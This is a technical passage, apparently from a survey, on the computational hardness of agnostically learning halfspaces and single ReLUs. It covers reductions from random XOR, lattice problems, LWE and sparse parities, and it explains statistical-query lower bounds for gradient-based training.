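The halfspace theorem does not transfer directly to ReLU regression. A halfspace's prediction depends only on the sign of its score, so the score may be 1 on one positive point and 50 on another. Under squared loss, a ReLU's output must match the label itself, and an output of 50 where the label is 1 gives a squared error of 2,401. In *Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise* (2022), Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues overcame this difficulty. Under the same XOR assumption, they proved that no efficient learner, proper or improper, guarantees C·OPT + ε for a single ReLU or sigmoid, for any constant C.

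The reduction relabels the two classes with two values that the unit can output, such as 0 and 1 for a ReLU. The polynomial inside the unit must then equal 1 at points labelled 1 and be at most 0 at points labelled 0. It must also be negative for all atypical sums, so that the ReLU outputs 0 there and the loss from a wrong answer is at most about 1.

For example, suppose the construction uses four hidden input bits, each ±1, and the label is 1 if their product is +1 and 0 otherwise. Let s be the sum of the four bits, and consider the unit max(0, 1 − s²/4).

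| Sum s | Settings of the four bits | Label | 1 − s²/4 | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 or −2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 or −4 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

The unit is right on 14 of the 16 settings, so its squared error is 1/8, compared with 1/4 for always predicting 1/2. Expanding s² shows that 1 − s²/4 equals −1/2 times the sum of the six products of pairs of hidden bits. If the input lists all pairwise products, the unit is an ordinary ReLU with weight −1/2 on six coordinates. The learner does not know which four of the n bits matter. The unit always errs on the same inputs, which is the kind of label noise that the agnostic setting permits and the conditional-mean model excludes.

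With more bits and a higher degree, the error on atypical sums shrinks towards zero. The majority step needs extra work here because adding up the polynomials gives a total with the right sign but the wrong size. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore apply a second polynomial that maps every positive total to 1 and every negative total to 0 or less. They also replace Daniely's check on the formula with a simpler step. They negate each value in every constraint at random and adjust the label to match, which makes the sums typical for any assignment.

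The final step compares the learner's squared error on structured data with its error on random labels. If the construction makes OPT at most 1/(16C) on structured data and ε = 1/16, a learner with the guarantee C·OPT + ε has error at most 1/8. If the labels are coin tosses, no prediction on an unseen point has expected squared error below 1/4. Since the learner sees only a vanishing fraction of the points, its error then exceeds 1/6, so measuring the error distinguishes the two cases.

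The theorem covers every non-constant activation function that levels off on at least one side, including the sigmoid, tanh and Swish. The flat side is essential, as it was in the reduction from set cover. Diakonikolas and colleagues leave open exactly which activations make the problem hard. They also prove a version for statistical-query algorithms without any unproved assumption.

This is consistent with the 2017 improper learner for a single bounded ReLU, because the hard instances have weights that grow polynomially with d. Rescaling the weight vectors to length 1 shrinks the labels, so a constant ε becomes 1/poly(d) and that learner's running time of 2^(O(1/ε)) · poly(d) becomes exponential in a power of d. In both settings, polynomially many examples contain enough information to find a good unit, so the obstacle is computing time.

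### The same conclusion from lattice problems

The XOR assumption is about random instances, which might turn out to be easy even if the worst instances are hard. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2023) avoids this risk by assuming only that certain lattice problems are hard on their worst instances. A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of n given vectors. One of these problems is to decide whether the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice is below a given length or exceeds it by a polynomial factor.

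Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an algorithm for a continuous form of Learning with Errors, a random problem, could be used to solve every instance of these lattice problems on a quantum computer. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan gave a classical counterpart in 2022. Tiegel turns this random problem into a learning problem. The inputs are Gaussian except along one secret direction, where they cluster in thin parallel slabs about 1/(4√n) apart, with labels that alternate from slab to slab. Anyone who knows the direction can compute the label from the input, but an efficient algorithm that does not know it cannot distinguish the data from Gaussian points with random labels.

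A polynomial along the secret direction that changes sign between neighbouring slabs classifies the central slabs correctly. The outer slabs contain so few points that ignoring them adds little error. As in Daniely's proof, using all the products of coordinates as features turns the polynomial into a halfspace in a much higher dimension d.

Tiegel concludes that no polynomial-time learner achieves error 1/2 − 1/poly(d), even when OPT is as small as exp(−(log d)^(1−ν)) for a constant ν between 0 and 1. This matches the stronger form of Daniely's theorem. Expanding the inputs into products makes them non-Gaussian, so Tiegel's separate theorem for Gaussian inputs uses a different construction.

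The expansion requires a strong assumption about running time. The lattice dimension n is only about (log d)^(1+ν), so a lattice algorithm running in time e^(√n) would take time polynomial in d, and the proof would fail. Tiegel therefore assumes that no lattice algorithm runs in time 2^(n^δ) for any δ below 1. Even then, the theorem excludes running times only up to about d^((log d)^ν), slightly more than polynomial.

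### The equivalence between learning and refutation

Daniely's argument turns a learner into a test. Kothari and Livni (2017), in *Agnostic Learning by Refuting*, proved the converse, that a test can be turned into a learner. They defined the refutation complexity of a class as the smallest number of examples an efficient algorithm needs to distinguish labels that correlate with some member of the class from uniformly random labels. This quantity exactly characterises how many examples efficient agnostic learning needs. Salil Vadhan independently found a similar relationship for the realizable case.

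Li, Ren and Zhong (2026), in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator*, give a distribution-free version, in which one learner must handle all input distributions. The step from test to learner starts with a test whose probability of outputting "structured" is at least 1/4 higher on N examples with their true labels than on the same examples with coin-toss labels. Replacing the true labels with coin tosses one at a time lowers this probability by at least 1/4 in total, so each replacement lowers it by at least 1/(4N) on average.

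The test is therefore slightly sensitive to whether any one label is true, and the learner can use this. To predict the label of a new point, the learner puts the point at a random position in the list, with true labels before it and labels chosen by coin tosses from that position on. If the test outputs "structured", the learner predicts the label it tossed for the new point, and otherwise it predicts the opposite. This is correct with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(8N). Agnostic boosting then brings the error to within ε of OPT, using a number of examples polynomial in N.

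Agnostic learning of a class is therefore hard exactly when the corresponding refutation test is hard. One way to challenge the hardness of learning halfspaces is to look for an efficient refutation test, which would yield an efficient learner.

Recent work uses the equivalence as a tool. Li and colleagues study algorithms that may guess a certificate and check it. Because "output a predictor" is an awkward goal for such algorithms, they use the refutation problem in place of learning. Assuming that these algorithms cannot refute random K-SAT formulas (the analogue of K-XOR with "or" in place of the product), they show that it is hard, given a list of points, to find labels that no conjunction predicts much better than chance. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) applies Kothari and Livni's lemma to learners that may request labels and must check their own assumptions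 about the data. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys many similar results, in which a procedure that separates structured objects from random ones is enough to construct a learner.

### Intersections of halfspaces and other classes

An older method, which Servedio traces to Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, uses public-key encryption. Anyone can generate labelled examples by encrypting bits they choose, with the encrypted text as the input and the original bit as the label. A good predictor would decrypt new messages. Kearns and Valiant used this to show that Boolean formulas and finite automata are hard to learn even in the realizable case, if problems such as breaking the RSA cryptosystem are hard.

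In 2009 Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov applied the same idea to intersections of halfspaces, using lattice-based encryption. An intersection of halfspaces is the region where a sum of ReLUs equals zero, so this class is close to one-hidden-layer networks. In *Information Loss Is All You Need*, Qian (2026) proved hardness for ReLU networks with two hidden layers, also without label noise. Tiegel notes that the encryption approach works only for classes that can express the decryption rule of a secure cryptosystem, and that it is unclear how to extend the argument to the agnostic case, where OPT is positive.

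Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved that DNF formulas are hard to learn under a hardness assumption about random K-SAT. Kearns and colleagues showed that an efficient agnostic learner for conjunctions would also learn DNF formulas, so the same assumption rules out efficient agnostic learning of conjunctions, even by improper learners.

### How well the assumptions stand up

The evidence for the XOR assumption comes mostly from the failure of known techniques. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − η of the constraints from formulas in which every assignment satisfies at most about half. The second group includes specially built formulas as well as random ones, and the XOR assumption is stronger because it restricts that group to random formulas. Daniely lists three broad families of algorithms that provably fail on random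 formulas with fewer than about n^(K/2) constraints. One is the sum-of-squares hierarchy, the strongest known hierarchy of convex relaxations.

Failures of this sort are weaker evidence for the assumption than they look. The lower bound for one of the three families, based on the resolution proof system, applies even to formulas with η = 0, which Gaussian elimination solves quickly. So an algebraic method can succeed where whole families of other algorithms fail. The assumption requires algebraic methods to fail when there is noise, and so far they have.

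The 2014 paper by Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz rested on a general conjecture about many kinds of random formulas, most of which nobody had studied. About a year later, Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer refuted the conjecture. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz then recovered one of the paper's results, the hardness of learning DNF formulas, by assuming instead that the better-studied random K-SAT problem is hard.

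Known algorithms are far from breaking the XOR assumption. To break it, an algorithm would have to work with roughly n^(√K) constraints for large K. An algorithm that needed only n^(K/4) constraints would be a major advance on the known n^(K/2), but Daniely's theorem would still stand. Li and colleagues' 2026 table of known refutation algorithms lists nothing close to n^(√K) for strong refutation. For fully random K-XOR, sum-of-squares algorithms provably need about n^(K/2) constraints.

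If the XOR assumption failed, the proof based on it would fail too, but that alone would not give a learner for halfspaces, because random XOR formulas are only one source of hard data sets. Tiegel's theorem would still hold for halfspaces, but we would lose the evidence that the constant-factor theorem for single ReLUs and sigmoids holds against general algorithms. If the lattice assumption failed, much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers would fail with it. An efficient learner that beat guessing whenever OPT is small would have to break both assumptions, so their agreement matters more than the strength of either.

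The two assumptions are not completely independent, because both concern the hardness of solving noisy linear equations. In one, the equations are modulo 2 with few variables each, and in the other they are modulo a larger number. Tiegel notes that the worst-case guarantees for Learning with Errors do not extend to equations modulo 2, and that the sparse version has no known worst-case guarantee. A new technique for solving noisy equations could conceivably undermine both assumptions.

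Both proofs also build their inputs by listing all products of up to a certain number of coordinates, so the hardness comes from the structure of the inputs. Diakonikolas and collaborators showed in 2020 that when the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian, an efficient learner for a single ReLU can achieve error within a constant factor of OPT.

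## Parity and lattice reductions when the inputs are Gaussian

A standard Gaussian input has no structure of this kind, so a reduction cannot choose where the points fall. In 2017 Mahdi Soltanolkotabi proved that gradient descent finds a single ReLU in polynomial time when the inputs are Gaussian and a ReLU fits the labels exactly. With Gaussian inputs and arbitrary labels, a learner can compete with the best halfspace by fitting a polynomial of degree about 1/ε² to the data, which takes time d^(O(1/ε²)). Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026), in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*, call this method the standard and practically the only choice. For any fixed ε it runs in time polynomial in d, whereas if the XOR or lattice assumption holds, no efficient learner beats guessing on arbitrary inputs.

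However, ε = 0.1 already means a degree of around 100, and an efficient agnostic learner must run in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. The labels are still arbitrary, so a reduction can plant a pattern in them. No efficient algorithm may be able to distinguish the pattern from random labels, yet some predictor in the class must predict it slightly better than chance. If ε is smaller than that predictor's advantage over chance, the learner must also beat chance, so its error can be used to test for the pattern, as in Daniely's method. The strength of the theorem depends on how large this advantage is when the pattern is hard to detect.

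### Sparse parities with noise

The input is a string of d random bits, each +1 or −1. An unknown set S contains k of the d coordinates, and the label is the product of the bits in S, flipped with probability η. The task, called learning sparse parities with noise, is to find S. (In this section k counts hidden coordinates, not hidden units.)

With d = 1,000, k = 6 and η = 0.1, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ possible sets. The right one agrees with about 90% of the labels, and each wrong one with about half. With 500 examples, the chance that any wrong set reaches 70% agreement is below 1%, so the data are enough to identify the right set and the only difficulty is the search. Partial guesses do not help, because the product of six random bits is independent of any five of them. Checking every set takes about d^k time, and the best known algorithm for constant noise, by Gregory Valiant, takes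 about d^(0.8k). The standard assumption is that every algorithm needs d^(Ω(k)) time.

*Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals* (Goel, Karmalkar and Klivans, 2019) reduces this problem to ReLU regression, following a method that Klivans and Kothari devised for halfspaces in 2014. The reduction multiplies each bit by the absolute value of a fresh standard normal variable. The sign of a standard normal variable is uniformly random and independent of its absolute value, so the new input is exactly Gaussian. Its label is the (noisy) product of the signs of the coordinates in S. For k = 2, this divides the plane into four quadrants with alternating labels.

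Take the ReLU with weight 1/√k on each coordinate in S and 0 elsewhere. When k = 2, the label is +1 if the two coordinates have the same sign, and their sum then tends to be far from 0. The ReLU's average output is 0.56 where the label is +1 and 0.23 where it is −1. Its correlation with the label (the average of output times label) is 0.165.

The correlation falls quickly as k grows. Each term of a polynomial of degree below k omits at least one hidden coordinate, and averaging over that coordinate's sign gives zero. Only the part of the ReLU that no such polynomial can capture is therefore correlated with the parity. To compute this part, Goel and colleagues expand the ReLU in Hermite polynomials, which are mutually uncorrelated under the Gaussian distribution. When k is 2, 6, 10 and so on, the terms of the resulting sum are all nonnegative, so none cancel. The first nonzero term alone gives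 a correlation of 0.127 for k = 2, 0.0014 for k = 6 and 0.00004 for k = 10. For large k, each extra variable roughly halves this value, so the correlation is at least 2^(−O(k)).

### Finding the variables one at a time

The reduction can now use a ReLU learner to find S. It recodes the labels as 0 and 1, deletes coordinate j from every input, and runs the learner on the remaining coordinates.

- If j is in S, the labels are independent of the remaining coordinates. The best ReLU without a threshold then has squared error ½ − 1/(4π), or about 0.420.
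- If j is not in S, the parity is intact and the best ReLU does better. With k = 2 and 10% noise its error is at most about 0.368.

We can therefore identify S by running the learner once for each of the d coordinates and measuring its error on fresh data each time. For this to work, ε must be smaller than the gap between the two cases, which is 2^(−O(k)) for constant noise. Setting k proportional to log(1/ε) gives the theorem that if learning sparse parities takes time d^(Ω(k)), then agnostically learning a ReLU on Gaussian inputs takes time d^(Ω(log(1/ε))). At ε = 1/d this is d^(Ω(log d)), which is superpolynomial.

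The proof assumes that the learner outputs a ReLU without a threshold. A constant prediction of ½ has squared error 0.25, well below 0.420, so a learner allowed to output other predictors could satisfy the guarantee without finding the parity. Using labels of +1 and −1 fixes this. No predictor then has squared error below 1 on coin tosses, while a suitably scaled ReLU has squared error 1 − 2ρ² on a noiseless parity, where ρ is the ReLU's correlation with the parity. Since ρ² is still 2^(−O(k)), the same bound holds for improper learners.

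This method cannot give a much stronger bound, because trying every set of about log(1/ε) coordinates solves its hard instances in time d^(O(log(1/ε))). At ε = 0.01, log₂(1/ε) is about 7, while the known algorithm for halfspaces has an exponent of order 1/ε² = 10,000. Closing that gap requires a pattern whose edge shrinks more slowly as the pattern gets harder to find.

### Learning with Errors and the square wave

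Learning with Errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, provides such a pattern. Fix a modulus q and a secret list of n whole numbers. Each example consists of a random list of n whole numbers and one last number, which is the list's inner product with the secret plus a small random error, modulo q. With q = 101 and the secret (12, 57, 80), the list (5, 33, 71) gives 7,621, which is 46 modulo 101, and an error of 2 makes this 48. The task is to distinguish such examples from examples whose last number is completely random. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would find the secret. With them, each step adds errors together, until they cover the whole range from 0 to 100 and the result no longer reveals the secret.

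The continuous version by Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang uses Gaussian inputs x and a hidden vector s. The number attached to x is s·x plus a little noise, modulo a fixed number, which we can take to be 2. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, turned these numbers into labels by rounding. They leave x unchanged and set the label to +1 if the number is below 1 and to −1 otherwise. If the numbers were random, the labels are fair coin tosses. If the numbers came from s, the labels are, apart from a few flips caused by the noise,

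y = (−1)^⌊s·x⌋,

where ⌊s·x⌋ is s·x rounded down. This is a square wave. It cuts space into parallel bands perpendicular to s, each 1/‖s‖ wide, with alternating labels. An algorithm that could distinguish the wave from coin tosses would solve continuous LWE.

Suppose ‖s‖ = 10, so each band is 0.1 wide, and consider the halfspace that predicts +1 when s·x ≥ 0. The bands nearest the origin on its positive side are as follows.

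| Value of s·x | Label | Share of inputs | Halfspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | +1 | 3.98% | right |
| 1 to 2 | −1 | 3.94% | wrong |
| 2 to 3 | +1 | 3.87% | right |
| 3 to 4 | −1 | 3.75% | wrong |
| 4 to 5 | +1 | 3.60% | right |
| 5 to 6 | −1 | 3.43% | wrong |

The Gaussian density falls away from the origin, so each band where the halfspace is right contains slightly more inputs than the next band, where it is wrong. On the positive side, the halfspace is right on 26.0% of all inputs and wrong on 24.0%, and the negative side has the same percentages by symmetry. Its correlation with the label is therefore about 0.04, and its error is 0.48. In general, the correlation is about 1/(‖s‖√(2π)). The Bayes risk of the clean wave is 0, because the input determines the label.

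A learner with ε = 0.01 must therefore reach an error of at most 0.49 when the labels come from the wave, while every predictor has an error of 0.50 when the labels are coin tosses. About 100,000 fresh examples are enough to tell these two errors apart.

The halfspace has an advantage because its output jumps from −1 to +1 at the origin. When we multiply the wave by a smooth function and average, neighbouring bands cancel almost perfectly. For the linear function s·x/‖s‖, the average is about 10^(−213) when ‖s‖ = 10. With the halfspace, the bands on either side of the jump don't cancel, and the remainder is proportional to the width of a band, which is 1/‖s‖.

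A ReLU has a bend instead of a jump, so its correlation with the labels is smaller, on the order of 1/‖s‖². For example, when ‖s‖ = 10, a ReLU along s with a unit weight vector and threshold 0.15 has a correlation of about 0.0005 with the labels. The improvement in squared error is proportional to the square of the correlation, so the best multiple of this ReLU lowers the error from 1 to about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁷. The reduction therefore works only if the learner is accurate to within a constant multiple of 1/‖s‖⁴.

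A ReLU without a threshold has almost no correlation with this wave. Shifting the bands by half their width, so that one is centred on the origin, raises the correlation to about 0.0005. The shifted labels are just as hard to distinguish from coin tosses, since the reduction can round the LWE numbers at any two opposite points of the cycle.

### Why the secret has to be short

In the standard form of continuous LWE, ‖s‖ is about √d. When d = 10⁶, the bands are 0.001 wide and the halfspace is wrong 49.98% of the time, so the reduction applies only when ε is below about 0.0002. Proving hardness for larger ε requires wider bands, and so a shorter s that is still hard to find.

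Diakonikolas and colleagues start from a form of LWE in which the secret has k nonzero entries, each +1 or −1. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan had shown that this form is as hard as ordinary LWE in a smaller dimension, chosen so that the two problems have similar numbers of possible secrets. With d = 10⁶ and k = 20, there are about 10¹⁰⁷ possible secrets, but each has length √20, or about 4.5. Converting the integer inputs to Gaussian ones multiplies this length by about √(log d), because the Gaussian must be wide enough for its remainders to look uniform in all d coordinates at once. Ignoring constants, ‖s‖ becomes √(k·log d), which is about 17 here instead of 1,000. The halfspace's advantage over guessing grows from 0.02 to 1.2 percentage points.

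The earlier conversion to Gaussian inputs also lost a factor of √(log N), where N is the number of examples. The loss arose because the converted inputs had to be so close to Gaussian that the difference would be undetectable from N examples. Since N can be almost as large as the running time that the theorem rules out, this loss would have weakened the bound considerably. Diakonikolas and colleagues noticed that the density of the converted inputs is close to the Gaussian density at every point, so discarding a few examples at random makes the inputs exactly Gaussian.

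If LWE in dimension n cannot be solved in time 2^(n^β) for any β < 1, then finding this sparse secret takes time at least about d^(k^β). This is nearly the time needed to find a k-sparse parity, but the halfspace's edge is about 1/√(k·log d) instead of 2^(−O(k)). Substituting k ≈ 1/(ε²·log d) gives the theorem for halfspaces, and k ≈ 1/(√ε·log d) gives the theorem for ReLUs. In both theorems, c > 0 is any constant.

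- **Halfspaces.** If ε ≤ 1/(log d)^(1/2+c), any learner that achieves OPT + ε on Gaussian inputs needs time at least d^(Ω((1/(ε√(log d)))^α)), for every constant α < 2.
- **ReLU regression.** If ε ≤ 1/(log d)^(2+c), any learner that achieves OPT + ε on Gaussian inputs needs time at least d^(Ω((1/(ε·log² d))^α)), for every constant α < 1/2.

Both bounds are capped at 2^(d^0.99), since brute force for halfspaces takes time only slightly more than exponential in d. They apply to both proper and improper learners. The ReLUs in the theorem have weight vectors of length at most 1. The 2017 learner for bounded ReLUs runs in time polynomial in d for fixed ε, but it also requires inputs of length at most 1. A Gaussian input has length about √d, so the two results do not conflict.

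### Halfspaces through the origin

Diakonikolas and colleagues show that at least one of two halfspaces must beat guessing, without computing the edge of either. The halfspaces have parallel boundaries and opposite orientations, and they overlap only in a thin slab inside a band labelled +1. Outside the slab they always disagree, so exactly one is right and their errors there add up to the probability of being outside. Inside it both predict +1 and are almost always right. The two errors therefore add up to less than 1, so one must be below 1/2. With ‖s‖ = 10 the slab contains about 1.3% of the inputs, so one of the two errs at most 49.3% of the time.

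This argument requires halfspaces whose boundaries do not pass through the origin. Many algorithms for Gaussian inputs assume that the target halfspace's boundary does, so their setting could still have been easier.

Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, prove the same bound for these halfspaces, over the same range of ε. They compute the edge directly, as the integral of the square wave against the Gaussian density on one side of the origin. A square wave is a sum of sine waves with frequencies in the ratio 1, 3, 5 and so on. Each sine contributes a positive amount to the integral, because its first half-cycle is positive and the density decreases away from the origin. The slowest sine contributes the most, and it alone gives an edge proportional to the width of a band. The noise in LWE multiplies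 its contribution by a factor close to 1 if the noise is small compared with the width of a band. At ‖s‖ = 10, their bound gives an error of at most 0.49, and the true error is 0.48.

Huang and Juba apply the same calculation to fairness auditing, where the task is to find the halfspace subgroup whose rate of positive labels differs most from the population's. Under the LWE assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subgroup whose unfairness is within any polynomial factor of the largest. This is stronger than the result for learning, where constant-factor guarantees are achievable, because the largest unfairness is exactly zero when the labels are coin tosses.

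Tiegel proved a similar theorem independently of the 2023 paper, using essentially the same square wave and assuming only that worst-case lattice problems are hard. The benchmark halfspace in Tiegel's proof already passes through the origin. The secret has length about √d, so the construction works directly only at ε ≈ 1/√d, where it gives a running-time lower bound of about d^(1/ε^(2−β)) for any β > 0, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent.

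This extends to larger ε if we put the hard instance in the first n = (log d)^(1+2c) coordinates and fill the others with independent normal variables. A learner whose time is polynomial in d would then solve the n-dimensional problem faster than the assumption allows, so the hardness holds at ε ≈ 1/√n = 1/(log d)^(1/2+c). The theorems based on sparse secrets also start at this ε. The conclusion that polynomial time is not enough, even for halfspaces through the origin, therefore does not depend on the details of the sparse-secret reduction.

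Tiegel's argument also covers classifiers given by the sign of a polynomial of degree ℓ. The polynomial can change sign at ℓ band edges instead of one, so its advantage over guessing grows in proportion to ℓ. With ‖s‖ = 10 and ℓ = 3, the error is about 0.44. The lower bound on the running time is about d^((ℓ/ε)^(2−β)), again up to logarithmic factors. When Tiegel's paper appeared, the best known algorithm took time d^(O(ℓ²/ε⁴)). Pesenti and colleagues have since shown that the same algorithm runs in time d to the power of about ℓ²/ε², so the upper and lower bounds nearly match for these classifiers too.

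### The gaps that remain

For halfspaces, the exponents in the upper and lower bounds differ by a logarithmic factor. With α close to 2, the bound from LWE is little more than 2^(1/ε²), whereas the algorithm takes time d^(O(1/ε²)). The LWE bound exceeds every polynomial in d only when 1/ε² is larger than log d, which is why the theorem starts just below ε = 1/√(log d). For larger values of ε that still tend to zero as d grows, the best evidence of hardness for general algorithms is Klivans and Kothari's parity reduction, which gives d^(Ω(log(1/ε))). At ε = 1/√(log d), the parity bound is d^(Ω(log log d)) and the algorithm takes time d^(O(log d)). The statistical-query lower bound has no such gap, but it applies only to statistical-query algorithms.

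The ReLU bounds are further apart. The exponent in the lower bound grows at most like 1/√ε, and the best known algorithm, by Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues (2020), takes time d^(poly(1/ε)). The bounds show that the exponent is a power of 1/ε, but they don't determine which power.

The LWE assumption here is stronger than cryptography usually needs, since it rules out all algorithms running in time 2^(n^β) with β < 1. The fastest known algorithms for the lattice problems behind it take time 2^(O(n)). Unlike Tiegel's theorem for arbitrary inputs, the theorems for Gaussian inputs would still imply hardness if the assumption turned out to be somewhat too strong. Even if LWE had a 2^(√n)-time algorithm, learning halfspaces on Gaussian inputs would take more than polynomial time for ε well below 1/log d. The evidence for larger ε is weaker, because it rests on the assumed hardness of learning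 sparse parities, which has no worst-case guarantee.

The most important gap in these reductions is that they do not show an additive guarantee is hard to achieve when some halfspace fits the data well. People who fit a halfspace to real data usually hope for 90% or 95% accuracy, but in every known hard instance with Gaussian inputs, the best halfspace errs almost half the time. Tiegel describes finding hard instances without this property as very desirable. On arbitrary inputs, however, the hard instances have OPT close to zero. On Gaussian inputs, polynomial-time algorithms achieve C·OPT + ε for a constant C, but that guarantee is useless when OPT is 48%.

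## Statistical-query lower bounds and the failure of gradient methods

The hardness results for Gaussian inputs discussed so far depend on unproved assumptions about sparse parities or lattices. Statistical-query (SQ) lower bounds need no such assumption because they restrict the learner instead. An SQ learner never sees individual examples and can only request averages over the distribution, which it receives with a small error. Many standard learning methods can work this way, including gradient descent on the average loss, so these bounds apply to much of neural network training.

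### Learning from averages alone

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical-query (SQ) model in the 1990s. The learner chooses a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, and an oracle returns some number within τ of the average of q over the distribution. The tolerance τ stands in for sample size, because an average over N examples typically differs from the true average by about 1/√N. Simulating one query therefore takes about 1/τ² examples, or 10,000 for a tolerance of 0.01. The learner can do unlimited computation between queries.

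Lower bounds come from counting how many possible targets one query can eliminate. Suppose the labels are ±1 and the target is one of s mutually uncorrelated functions, such as the parities of different sets of bits. Any query can then be written as a(x) + y·b(x), with b between −1 and 1. The average of a(x) is the same for every target, and the average of y·b(x) is the correlation of b with the target. The squares of b's correlations with the s functions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² targets have a correlation with b above the tolerance τ in absolute value. For all the others, the oracle may return the average of a(x), which is also the correct answer when the labels are uniformly random. Each query therefore eliminates at most 1/τ² targets, and the learner needs about s·τ² queries.

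A few hundred examples are enough to identify a parity that depends on an unknown six of 1,000 bits. There are roughly 10¹⁵ candidate parities, and an SQ learner with tolerance 0.001, equivalent to a million examples per query, eliminates at most a million of them with each query. It therefore needs over a billion queries.

The statistical dimension of a class measures how many nearly uncorrelated functions it contains. *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (Goel, Gollakota and Klivans, 2020) uses a version based on averages, the largest number D such that in every subset containing at least 1/D of the class, the average correlation between members is at most τ². Learning the class to a smaller error than always predicting zero then takes at least D queries of tolerance τ.

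### Gradient descent as a sequence of queries

For a single ReLU under squared loss, the derivative with respect to the weight w_i is the average over all inputs of a quantity that equals 2·(w·x − y)·x_i where the unit is active and zero elsewhere. Goel and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that this derivative splits into a term with y multiplied by a function of x and a term without y. Each term is an average that one query can estimate, so one step of gradient descent on d weights takes about 2d queries. Training a network with m hidden units for T steps takes on the order of dmT queries.

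SQ bounds place no restriction on the form of the learner's output, so they cover gradient descent on a network of any polynomial width. The NP-hardness theorems, by contrast, cover only networks as small as the benchmark.

A correlational query uses the label y only by multiplying it by a function of x, and such queries are enough to run gradient descent on squared loss. A general query can apply any function to the label, for instance to find how often y exceeds 3. With ±1 labels the two kinds are equivalent, since every query can be written as a(x) + y·b(x), but with real-valued labels general queries can be more powerful.

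The oracle is harsher than real training in one respect, because it may return the least helpful number within τ of the truth. The error of a real batch average is random, so an algorithm could in principle extract information from digits smaller than τ. *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vempala and Wilmes, 2019) proves a lower bound that avoids this objection. Its oracle returns a single bit, computed without adversarial error from one fresh example whose label carries some Gaussian noise, and learning certain polynomials of degree r still takes d^(Ω(r)) queries.

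Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train networks, updates the weights after a single example or a small batch. It uses individual examples, so SQ lower bounds do not rule out its success.

### Building a network from a one-unit learner

The proof by Goel and colleagues starts from a family of networks that Diakonikolas, Kane, Kontonis and Zarifis had just shown to be hard for SQ algorithms. Each network computes tanh(Σ a_i φ(w_i·x)), where φ is the activation, the k weight vectors w_i have length 1 and every a_i is ±1/k. The label is ±1 and its mean given x is the network's output, as in the conditional-mean model. Learning the family at tolerance d^(−Θ(k)) takes at least 2^(d^c) queries for some constant c > 0.

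Goel and colleagues show that an agnostic learner for a single unit could learn these networks. Each network applies tanh to a weighted average of single units, some with their signs flipped. Frank–Wolfe optimisation minimises a convex function over all such averages. In each round it finds the single unit that best matches the downhill direction and moves part of the way towards it.

1. Start with the score f(x) = 0.
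2. Replace every label y with the residual y′ = y − tanh(f(x)).
3. Run the agnostic learner on the pairs (x, y′). It returns a predictor h whose correlation with y′ is nearly as high as that of the best single unit.
4. In round t, counting from 0, replace f with a mixture that gives h the weight 2/(t + 2) and the old f the remaining weight. Return to step 2.

The residuals depend on all k hidden units and on the errors in the current score, so a learner that requires clean labels would not work in step 3. The learner may be improper, provided that h is not too large. Once f is known, y′ is a function of x and y, so a query about the residuals is also a query about the original labels, and the whole procedure stays within the SQ model.

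The method minimises the average of ln cosh(f(x)) − y·f(x), where f(x) is the score. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score is tanh(f(x)) − y, the negative of the residual. For ±1 labels the loss equals ln(1 + e^(−2y·f(x))) − ln 2, which is the logistic loss with the score doubled and a constant subtracted. Unlike the squared loss of tanh(f), it is convex in f. After T rounds, the loss exceeds that of the true network by at most 4D²/(T + 2), where D is the largest distance between two members of the one-unit class. For ReLUs D² is 2, so about 800 rounds reduce the excess to 0.01. The mean squared distance between tanh(f) and the true average label is then at most 0.02.

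If the one-unit learner uses Q queries, the procedure uses about Q/ε queries to reach excess ε. Since this total must be at least 2^(d^c), Q must be at least about ε·2^(d^c).

The remaining choice is k. A larger k makes the networks harder to detect, because the tolerance falls as d^(−Θ(k)). But the functions in the family may also shrink towards zero as k grows, and ε must be small enough to distinguish them from zero.

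- **ReLU.** The size of the functions, measured as a root mean square, is at least of order 1/k⁶. This allows k to be about ε^(−1/12).
- **Sigmoid.** The size may fall as e^(−O(√k)), so k is about log²(1/ε).
- **Halfspace.** Here the outer function is a sign instead of tanh, so the outputs are ±1 and do not shrink. The proof replaces the sign with a ramp of slope k/2, and the steepness limits k to about 1/ε.

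Any SQ learner must therefore use either about ε·2^(d^c) queries or a tolerance finer than d^(−Θ(k)) for these values of k. For halfspaces, this means about d^(Θ(1/ε)) examples. The ReLU exponent grows very slowly. Ignoring constants, ε^(−1/12) reaches 10 only at ε = 10⁻¹². The result still rules out SQ learners that run in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

The lower bound on the number of queries counterintuitively gets weaker as ε falls. Goel, Gollakota and Klivans explain in an appendix that the difficulty of telling the networks apart from coin tosses depends only on the tolerance. A smaller ε allows a larger k and therefore a finer tolerance, and the results for different ε are separate trade-offs between the number of queries and the tolerance.

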